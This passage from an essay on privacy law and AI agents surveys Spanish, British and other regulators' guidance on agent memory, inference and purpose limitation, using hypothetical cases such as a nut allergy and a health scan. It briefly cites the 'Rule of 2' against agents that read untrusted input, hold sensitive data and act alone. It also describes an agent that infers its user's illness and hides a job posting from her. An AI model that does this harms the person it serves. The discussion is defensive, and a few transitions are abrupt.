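Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists four official papers on agents. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor published one in November 2025, and the British, Spanish and Turkish regulators published the others between January and March 2026. The Spanish paper, AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), explicitly excludes agents in the domestic sphere, so it offers little direct guidance on the brother's agent, though much of its design advice would still apply.

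In one AEPD example, a business needs to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. An agent could download the list, which would expose everyone on it, or ask the organizer about only that employee. AEPD also describes memory stores that keep each purpose, case and user separate, and at a minimum wants different kinds of processing kept separate. As a starting point for security, it recommends a "Rule of 2", under which an agent without human supervision should never have all three of these abilities: processing input from untrusted sources, accessing sensitive information, and acting automatically.

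Matt Robb's agent had all three, because it read strangers' messages, had his home address and replied by itself. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, cites a version of the rule from Meta's AI blog.

The British regulator, the ICO, addresses inference more directly. Its *Data protection and privacy risks* says an organization should assess whether its agent could infer sensitive facts while doing an ordinary task. If so, the organization needs a legal ground for those inferences and must make people aware of them, or it could restrict the agent's ability to make them. The report also warns against defining purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do, and against giving agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". The ICO's summary of the report lists the concentration of personal information in personal assistants as a new risk.

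CIANum proposes showing the user, for every task, which data the agents used, which outside services they contacted and in what order. It also recommends memories that expire and a separate session for each kind of processing. A complete log would help the woman find out why a job posting was missing, but it would also be another record of her inferred illness.

She might also have a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The AEPD's criteria for a significant effect include a decision's potential to change someone's circumstances or choices, so losing the chance of six months abroad could qualify. An agent that filters its own user's search results is an unusual case for Article 22, but the article does cover the use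 of information, which the five parameters do not.

### Purpose limitation and contextual norms

Suppose Lena's provider uses the hospital scan to choose advertisements for her. Advertising has no real link to moving a meeting, the data concern her health, and she might be upset to see the advertisements. Under the compatibility test, these factors weigh heavily against the new use. Contextual integrity leads to the same conclusion because patients do not expect advertisers to learn of their scans.

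The regulators' suggestion to keep a separate memory for each purpose conflicts with contextual integrity in a more ordinary case. A mother asks her agent to fill in the form for her son's school trip, and the agent saves a note that he is allergic to nuts. A month later, she asks it to accept an invitation to a birthday party. Any friend of the family would expect the agent to tell the host about the allergy, and doing so would be consistent with contextual integrity. But if the provider separates the memories, the note stays with the school trip and the agent accepts the invitation without mentioning the allergy.

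The provider could define the purpose as "looking after the family", but the ICO warns against such broad purposes. Nissenbaum explicitly does not equate privacy with data minimization. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, Apthorpe used Discord's age checks and Meta's AI-driven advertising to show how data minimization and contextual integrity can diverge.

The agent could ask the mother whether the host should know about the allergy, but it would have to remember the allergy from the school trip to do so.
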